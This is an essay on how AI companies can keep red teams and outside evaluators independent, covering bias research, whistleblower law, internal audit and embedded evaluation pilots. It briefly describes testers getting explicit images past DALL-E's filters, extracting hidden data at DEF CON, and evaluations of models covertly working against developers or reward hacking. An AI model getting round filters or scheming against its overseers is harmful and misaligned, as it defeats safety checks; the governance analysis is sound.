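Evidence of bias is easier to get from experiments than from disputed dismissals. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files using two scales. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was larger on the scale that required more judgement. Harm severity ratings also require a lot of judgement, so they may be vulnerable to the same bias.

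Honest experts may still be biased towards their employers. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's judgements favoured the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

A company could run a similar experiment on its red team. It would give all the testers the same 100 replies, but show a randomly chosen half of the testers the launch date and the engineers' names. If that half rated the replies as clearly less severe, the information would be biasing them as a group, though the company couldn't tell which testers it had affected. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the team is independent, because the experiment would miss pressures that affect both halves equally, such as salaries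 and shares.

### Committed employees and conflicted outsiders

Employees often care about safety and know more about the risks than anyone else. Korbak and colleagues write that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". The lawmakers' letter offers some support for this. It says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

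Insiders have also corrected a company's public account. According to a letter to Altman from the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan, Microsoft first denied testing GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, even though a slowdown was not in their employer's short-term commercial interest.

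This is a good argument for having employees do much of the testing, but a weaker one for letting them alone decide how serious a harm is. The employees who warned about monitoring knew enough to see the problem, but they couldn't make executives act. Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is also safer than being the only person to hold up a launch. Commitment can itself create bias, because a tester who believes their employer is more careful than its rivals may accept a harmful release to help the company stay ahead.

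Outsiders have conflicts too. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies may reward outside experts with prestige, free use of their models or the prospect of a job. The forensic experts in the experiment were also hired outsiders. A rival may want a product to look dangerous, and a charity may attract more donations if it does. But these interests don't all bias judgments in the same direction. If an employee with shares in the company and a women's shelter that raises money by publicising danger both call a reply severe, their interests can't easily explain the agreement.

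## Giving the team power to disagree and be heard

Even if an employee and a women's shelter both call a reply severely harmful, the company can release the product unchanged. Whether it does depends largely on rules written before the dispute began. Suppose the marriage assistant's red team reports, three weeks before launch, that the assistant often advises women in danger to confide in relatives.

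### From appointment to written answer

The head of the red team needs a boss who doesn't gain from the launch. If the assistant's product manager appoints the head, sets the budget and decides the bonus, any finding against the assistant is a complaint against the team's own boss. It is better for an executive outside the product group to do all three, and for the head's dismissal to require approval from a board committee. The committee could also review the dismissal of any tester who had recently escalated a finding, so that someone besides management would see the evidence in disputes like the one over the three OpenAI researchers. These changes would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the company still pays everyone involved.

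The team should send its reports to that executive and to the board committee at the same time. If reports reach the board only through the product group, the group may soften "this advice could get her killed" to "tone issues in family advice".

Product managers have information about a launch that testers need, so they should be able to add tests, but they shouldn't be able to remove any. A manager can also reduce testing without removing a test, by allowing two weeks for work that needs six or by handing over the Tamil version of the product on the last day. The release report should therefore list what the team wanted to test and couldn't, who made the decision that prevented it, and why.

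A company can let its red team advise against a release, hold it temporarily, or veto it. Advice is usually too weak to delay a scheduled launch. A permanent veto would let the team alone decide how much help other users should lose to prevent a harm, and would give managers a strong reason to staff the team with people who rarely object. For most harms, a temporary hold seems best. For example, the team could stop the launch for ten working days, and only a named senior executive could lift the hold early, in writing, with a copy to the board. The company could also release only part of the product, for instance by switching off advice about secret relationships until engineers have redesigned it.

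Whoever approves the release should also see the original ratings and reasons that the team keeps for a disputed reply. If the team settles on "moderate", a tester who rated the reply "severe" should be able to attach a page of reasons to the release report. The approver then signs to confirm that they have read the page.

Every serious finding also needs one named person who must answer it in writing. That person can promise a fix, dispute the finding or accept the risk. Accepting the risk would mean signing a sentence such as "Until March, the assistant will sometimes advise women in danger to confide in relatives who may hurt them." Few managers would want to sign that, and some would find the money for a fix instead. The answer needs a deadline, after which the finding goes automatically to the next level of management. Even courts sometimes omit deadlines. ABC News reports that Meta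 has none for introducing the child safeguards that a New Mexico judge ordered in August 2026.

### The bank regulators' test

US bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Banks use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to, and the people who build a model have reasons to defend it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators wrote that this depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

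Incentives are a reviewer's reasons to examine the model thoroughly and report honestly. The regulators generally wanted reviewers who had no stake in whether the model passed. Competence is the knowledge needed to find the model's faults. Influence is the ability to get those faults fixed, which comes from formal authority, standing among colleagues and the support of senior managers.

On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps effective challenge and its three requirements, now worded as expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. It is less strict about structure because the regulators now hold that a review's quality depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how a bank organises its risk department.

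Neither version obliges an AI company to do anything, so for a red team the test is only a good idea from another industry. The 2026 guidance is for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the OCC announced that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems (OCC, 2026).

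Incentives matter as well as independence. A tester with a fixed salary and no company shares may be independent but may have no reason to spend six weeks talking to caseworkers in Chennai.

### A red team with two of the three

Suppose the marriage assistant's testers include a caseworker and a family lawyer from Chennai. The testers have the power to hold a release, but their bonuses depend on launching on time. They know what can happen to a woman who follows the assistant's advice, yet they persuade themselves that the problem can wait for the next version. This team has competence and influence without the right incentives. Its records would show nothing wrong, so the company might discover the problem only by comparing the testers' blind ratings with their official ones.

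A team of security engineers could report directly to the board and earn the same pay whatever they find. They would have influence and the right incentives but would lack the competence to judge this kind of harm. They would delay the launch over a filter that lets slurs through, yet approve the dangerous advice because it sounds kind. This might be the most misleading of these teams, because its direct line to the board makes its approval look trustworthy.

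A third team might consist of the caseworker and the lawyer on fixed pay, with no power to delay a launch. They recognise the danger and describe it plainly, but the product manager still launches on schedule. If the New Mexico filings are accurate, Meta's child safety staff were in roughly this position over companion chatbots in early 2024.

Strength in two areas doesn't make up for weakness in the third, because the three success rates multiply. If the team recognises 90% of harms and reports 90% of those, but the company fixes only 10% of the harms reported, about 8% of all the harms get fixed. Hiring experts who recognise every harm would raise that only to 9%, while fixing half of the reported harms would raise it to about 40%.

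### Three lines and an internal auditor

Most listed companies, and banks especially, divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which does neither job and reports to the board on whether the other two are working. The marriage assistant's red team belongs in the second line, but if it sits inside the product group, it is in effect part of the first.

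Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the leading AI companies should add the third line, internal audit. Most board members work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer would tell the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that report. Auditors could challenge convenient readings of the red team's results in the meetings where staff interpret them, and check whether the company follows its own safety policy. They wouldn't need to repeat the tests. Schuett also suggests the auditors as a contact for whistleblowers, since auditors don't answer to management.

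In a 2024 revision of the article, Schuett found no public sign that any leading developer had such a function. Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow decisions down, that executives often find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

A well-informed board may still be unable to act. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who defied him could lose their seats. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether an internal auditor would have changed anything in that case.

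Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditing how a company makes decisions is the cheapest approach, because it relies mainly on interviews and documents, but that it can miss what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known flaws unfixed and attackers exploited them.

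An auditor therefore needs to look at some of the test results, which takes expertise. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. For the marriage assistant, a caseworker could reread a sample of the replies that the red team passed. Staff who move from the red team to internal audit should wait before they audit tests they helped design. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for a chatbot, so the paper also describes quick reviews that take six to eight weeks. A release that went ahead without the required safety approval could prompt such a review.

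The paper is mainly about catastrophic risks. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar focus. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking how they manage systemic risks and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. Auditors normally plan their work around the company's ranking of its risks, which may put dangerous advice to women in Tamil Nadu near the bottom. Unless the board explicitly adds social harms to the plan, the auditor will probably never examine them.

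Putting the red team in the second line stops developers from judging their own work, but the same chief executive controls both groups. Internal audit gives the board a source of information besides the executives, but the board acts for the company and can keep what it learns confidential. Outside specialists add knowledge, but the company chooses them and decides what they see. Unless a law requires an outside audit or disclosure, users may learn nothing about what any of these groups find.

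### What whistleblower laws leave out

A tester whom the board ignores may consider going to the authorities. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

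A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of teenagers to harm themselves would probably fall outside this definition, because each case would be a separate incident and none would fit the list. For harms like these, California employees must rely on an older, general law that protects them if they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also depends on a breach of law, though it protects more people.

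| | SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk | California's general rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others, including relatives who could suffer retaliation at work |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A suspected violation of law | A suspected breach of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy |
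| Whether they can go public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Yes, in limited cases, such as imminent danger or a failure by the authorities to act |

A tester who reports that the marriage assistant leaks private conversations would therefore have a good claim to protection in both places. One who reports the advice it gives to women in danger would have to identify a law that the advice breaks. Reports of caste bias are hard to bring under the European directive, because its list doesn't include discrimination law as such. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which may help testers of some products. Member states can also give wider protection than the directive requires.

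The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often use contractors for red teaming, and that neither California rule covers them. A caseworker on an hourly contract could lose it for speaking up and have no claim under these rules. The institute notes that New York's law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

It is also unclear which employees SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule covers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow", while the Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety. A tester who works only on caste and family violence can't be sure the rule covers them, and may not want to go to court to settle the question.

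SB 53 does improve internal reporting at the largest companies. A developer that has trained a model above a set computing threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly updates to the board. According to the text on FindLaw, the law also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. However, the company may be able to work out who made a report, and the law doesn't explicitly stop it from trying. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation. The more serious threat is a lawsuit by the employee, who can seek damages and legal fees.

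A company can fill many of these gaps itself. It could promise in its contracts with employees and contractors not to punish anyone who reports a serious harm in good faith, whether or not the harm is illegal. The contracts should also name the regulators and outside experts a tester may consult without asking permission.

### Meta's test results from June 2025

The New Mexico trial gave outsiders a rare look at an internal red team's results. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on an internal document dated 6 June 2025, in which a Meta chatbot product failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm. Meta replied that the test results were why it never launched the product.

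The results suggest that the team had some competence, since it tested for serious harms and recorded many failures. Red teams usually write prompts meant to cause trouble, so the results don't mean that two-thirds of ordinary conversations would have gone wrong. The percentages alone don't show how many prompts the testers used, how they chose them, or what they missed. In June 2025 Meta's "Content Risk Standards" still allowed romantic conversations with children, so if the testers scored replies against those standards, some harmful replies would have counted as passes.

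If Meta's account is right, this red team also had influence. A red team's work is meant to lead a company to cancel a product when the results are bad, though companies rarely get credit for doing so. Companies also drop products for commercial reasons, so the evidence would be stronger if Meta published the decision with its date, the reasons for it and the name of the person who made it.

Cancelling a product that nobody uses is also much easier than withdrawing a popular one. Teenagers could use Meta's existing AI characters until January 2026, seven months after the report. If those characters relied on the same model or safeguards, the June results should have prompted an urgent review of them. The published figures don't show whether the characters did rely on them, or whether anyone conducted such a review.

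Disclosure was the weakest part. The public learned of the results eight months later, and only because a state had sued. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, was a key witness in the case, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). McCoy co-directs that centre and had co-written a critical study of Instagram's protections for teenagers, so the jury heard about Meta's record partly from one of its critics. Meta's explanation would probably have been more convincing if the company had announced in 2025 that it had tested the product, found these failures and stopped the launch, rather than explaining this during a trial.

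Publishing results every year would also make it harder for a company to stop recording faults, because the company would have to explain why the reports had stopped.

### What a company should publish about its red team

A company has good reasons to withhold testers' names, working attack prompts, personal data and any illegal material. It can still publish the following for each major release, or once a year if the team is so small that the details would identify someone:

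- The fields in which members have trained or worked, with their years of experience and the languages they read. The company should say which fields it covered with outside experts and which it didn't cover at all.
- The hours spent testing each kind of harm in each language, and how many of them came before the decision to release.
- The scope of the tests, including the product version, the harms on the original list, and anything that someone removed or that the team ran out of time to test, with the reason.
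- The findings, as the number of attempts and failures for each harm, with the severity ratings, how testers chose the prompts, and which rules they used to judge the replies. This should include products that the company decided not to launch.
- The fixes, with the number of findings that engineers have fixed and the team has retested, the number still open, and the date by which someone has promised to deal with each serious one.
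- The objections that managers overruled, with the harm concerned, the rank of the person who decided, and the reason. If a company reports none for several years, readers should ask whether its managers always accept the team's advice or its testers have stopped objecting.

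## Adding outside experts and evaluators

Even when a company publishes all of this, readers still have to take its word for it. Outsiders can check some of its claims and supply knowledge that its employees lack, but few arrangements do both. For example, a hired expert may know a great deal about family violence but have no say over a release. An evaluator with access to the company's internal records may not know what dowry is.

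The table shows the usual terms of the main arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Expertise it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | The company | Usually the company | Briefings and discussions | Mostly the company | Academic and clinical knowledge |
| Contracted red-teamers | The company | Usually the company | A chat window or programming interface, often before release | The company, often through non-disclosure agreements | Languages, regions, law, medicine and other fields |
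| Public exercise | The organisers, who may admit anyone | Sponsors, governments and AI companies | A chat window, often for a short session | The organisers, within terms agreed with the companies | A wide range of backgrounds |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Donors or the company | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluators, subject to redactions | Mainly AI alignment and severe risks |
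| Independent verification organisation | Often the company, from an approved list | Not settled | Whatever the law or contract provides | Not settled | So far, mainly catastrophic risks |

### OpenAI's well-being council

An advisory council is easy to set up because the company still makes its own decisions. OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The eight members worked in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and public health, and OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its decisions. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

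In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed this "adult mode", according to a Wall Street Journal report published in March. Members reportedly warned that sexual conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use it. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which suggests the second warning was sound.

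In January, OpenAI carried on with the plan despite the unanimous opposition of the council's eight specialists. It also dismissed Beiermeister that month. In March it postponed the launch, saying that other work had priority. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after concerns from staff and investors. The council got the result it wanted, but no public evidence shows that its advice was the reason.

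The council had expertise but no authority, and the public learned its views only because someone told a newspaper. A company that wants more from its advisers could promise to answer in writing, before launch, any objection that most of them share. It could also let them publish the objection if the answer doesn't satisfy them. Advisers also need to see test results, because a psychologist can't tell from a description in a meeting how a product will reply to a lonely 16-year-old.

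### Contracted red-teamers

Contracted red-teamers get to use the product. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons OpenAI hires them: to discover new risks, find ways around existing safeguards, add specialist knowledge, and obtain an independent assessment.

The paper gives an example of each of the first three. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Other testers got sexually explicit pictures past the filters of DALL-E, an image generator, by describing things that look like what the filters block. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Scientists assessed how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments. The paper also mentions regional politics, cultural contexts and law as subjects on which outsiders can help.

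Gillespie and colleagues describe the 50 or more experts OpenAI consulted on GPT-4 as coming mainly from trust and safety and cybersecurity, but OpenAI's own list of their fields was wider and included law, healthcare, education and fairness. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that how it found them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. For GPT-4o in 2024, it reported using more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. This group was larger and probably more varied, but many of the languages probably had only one or two testers, and the figures don't show what the testers knew about caste or family violence.

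The fourth reason, independence, is the weakest. Ahmad and colleagues write that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but OpenAI selects the testers. When it set up a standing network of them in 2023, it told applicants that it would pay them and that projects often involved non-disclosure agreements. Internal teams also usually decide first what to test, because they know the model and have seen the early results. Outsiders can then refine or widen the list. If nobody at the company thinks of dowry, the company is unlikely to recruit the caseworker who would have added it.

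The version that outside experts test also matters. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing a model without safeguards reveals the underlying risk, but the findings may be out of date once the safeguards are in place. Experts who test the released product see exactly what users will get, but too late to protect the first users. For the marriage assistant, the caseworker should probably test a nearly finished version, while there is still time to redesign the advice.

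OpenAI now also describes a broader programme of outside testing, which includes independent evaluations of areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject-matter experts try real tasks from their field. A family lawyer from Chennai could take part in the expert sessions if the company invited one.

### Public exercises

In a public exercise, a company has little control over who tests its model. At the 2023 DEF CON event, AI companies supplied the models and anyone who queued could take part. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and didn't know which company's model they were attacking. That was enough time to extract a hidden credit card number, but not to test how a model responds to someone playing a frightened wife over several weeks of conversation.

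Organisers can instead recruit people with particular knowledge. In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a red-teaming challenge with teams from nine Asian countries, including India. The teams looked for cultural bias in English and regional languages, and their members included specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Because a government chose the subject, the testing didn't depend on a company having already listed cultural bias as a harm.

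Public exercises are still one-off events, and companies have no duty to fix the problems participants find. Participants also can't tell what happened to the internal team's own findings, because they see only the model's replies.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, can examine more and might be able to discover that managers ignored a red team's warning. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then Altman promised to admit such evaluators.

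Anthropic started with METR, the research group that had examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide.

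Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is in tension with these conditions. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation unit may not feel that secure. Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

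Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR, Anthropic let it share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

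METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is valuable because readers know what they are taking on trust, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

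Redactions don't always go this far. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The subject may explain the difference. Competitors could gain a lot from details of how a company speeds up its research, but very little from a marriage assistant's replies in Tamil. Companies should therefore find it easier to allow full publication on social harms than on the subjects they have opened up so far.

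### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 cover four organisations with different tasks:

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended.
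- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

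Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce works on-site for six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce describes this access as not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part.

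Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish anything about internal-only models, so the public won't learn about a fault that it finds only in one of those models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above management will see them.

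Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

A more important term for judging whether a company listens to its testers is that Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester said that a manager had told them to drop a finding and left no written trace, and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the tester said. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken,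 but it protects the company most when nobody kept a record.

The limits on access have already caused problems. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations might accomplish little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

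### The dispute over publication

The right to publish was in dispute for weeks before these agreements. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets.

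Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

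Anthropic's distinction is understandable, but it means that a new evaluator must please the company before being free to criticise it. A women's shelter assessing the marriage assistant would presumably start without that freedom.

Companies have some reason to fear leaks, since evaluators may go on to work for a rival. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The first measure could stop staff from speaking frankly. The second would reduce the chance of a leak but shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Another person's account in the same story suggests a harder problem, which is that the information that shows how risky a model is can also be what a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

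### What these evaluators leave to the internal team

Almost all of this work concerns severe risks and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. A model could pass Apollo's assessment and still advise a woman in Chennai to introduce her boyfriend to her brothers, because that advice doesn't conflict with the developer's intentions. Transluce is interested in manipulation, which is closer to everyday harm, and Accenture might get closer still because it knows how businesses use AI. But nobody has announced an embedded assessment of caste bias, defamation or advice to abused women.

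Internal teams therefore remain largely responsible for evaluating cultural and legal harms, and the publicity around embedded evaluation could make this easier to overlook. A customer who reads that independent experts work inside a company may assume that those experts have checked for discrimination.

The evaluators' backgrounds may reinforce the gap. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long given priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties don't show that an assessment is wrong, but a more serious concern is that even evaluators who are financially independent of a developer may share its employees' blind spots. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites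 research describing a risk of ideological "monoculture", because many evaluators share social networks and ideas about AI risk with company staff.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require or encourage outside evaluation, with much the same focus. Kalkar and colleagues survey the American laws:

- Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies. The audits concern catastrophic risks, and the law names no authority to approve the auditors.
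- California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that assess AI systems without depending on their makers. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require any company to use one. Under a companion law, AB 1405, anyone who audits AI must join a state register by 2029.
- In Connecticut, a law from May 2026, HB 5222, creates a pilot with up to five IVOs that assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

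Connecticut's pilot is the most likely of these to reach ordinary products, because it examines whole systems and isn't limited to catastrophes. It also gives companies an incentive to volunteer, but that incentive is risky because a company facing lawsuits will prefer the verifier most likely to pass it.

In the EU, companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must normally have qualified independent external evaluators assess systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. They are exempt if their model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty. After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable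 models. Like the code's rules on qualifications, these requirements apply only to systemic risks, so a company could comply fully without consulting anyone about other harms, such as those involving dowry.

Kalkar and colleagues also want verification to cover products in everyday use. They point out that the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the first use may warrant an outside evaluation. They propose that each verdict apply only to a particular version, purpose and group of users. A pass for the marriage assistant in Hindi would not cover its use in Tamil, and the pass would lapse if engineers replaced the model.

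Their proposals on access are also stricter than the 2026 agreements. The evaluator would state in advance what information it needs, an oversight body would check that the request is proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If information is still missing, the evaluator could return a finding of insufficient evidence, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records. Every evaluation would produce a public statement of its scope, result and limits, while the company and oversight body would receive the full findings.

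Teams would need local knowledge as well as technical skill. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal to include people with disabilities in red teams and to run tests in homes and workplaces. They also suggest testing evaluators' proficiency, as forensic laboratories do. Two of the paper's four writers work at Humane Intelligence, a company that runs evaluations, so they have some interest in a larger market for evaluations. Their criticism of current laws still holds, because readers can check it against the laws themselves.

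### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Formal independence does little if auditors need the companies they audit to hire them again. The best evidence on how to change this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain plants had to commission yearly pollution audits for the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants.

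They left about half the plants under the old rules. For the others, chosen at random, they changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

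Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically differ from one another. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

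Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure smoke but lacked independence under the old system, so training them would have achieved little.

Because the researchers in the trial changed everything at once, they couldn't say with confidence how much each part contributed. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants, since honest audits would presumably not reduce pollution if nobody acted on them.

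### What carries over to AI

Central payment carries over most easily. Kalkar and colleagues propose to separate who pays from who evaluates through a common fund run by an administrator. They want to avoid burdening taxpayers, so companies would probably pay into the fund. A protected reserve within it would pay for a second, uninvolved panel when a company disputes a finding. Paying evaluators through the fund would remove their direct reason to please the company, though somebody must then make sure that the administrator doesn't have favourites.

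Random assignment needs a pool of qualified people, and that pool is small for alignment work inside the leading companies. Any security team would also be alarmed at giving a randomly chosen evaluator access to sensitive models. Random assignment should be easier for social harms. India has many caseworkers and family lawyers, who could assess the marriage assistant through a chat window without access to its code. Gujarat's method may therefore work better for the harms that embedded evaluators currently neglect than for the ones they study.

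Back-checks are harder to apply to AI evaluations, because a second team can measure smoke again but may reasonably disagree about a model's reply. Suppose a false pass earns an evaluator *g* in future work, a back-check exposes it with probability *q*, and the evaluator loses *L* if exposed. The evaluator does better by being honest if *q* × *L* is greater than *g*. If back-checks cover 20% of verdicts and expose every false one they cover, *L* must be more than five times *g*. If half the false verdicts can pass as differences of opinion, *q* falls to 10% and *L* must be more than ten times *g*.

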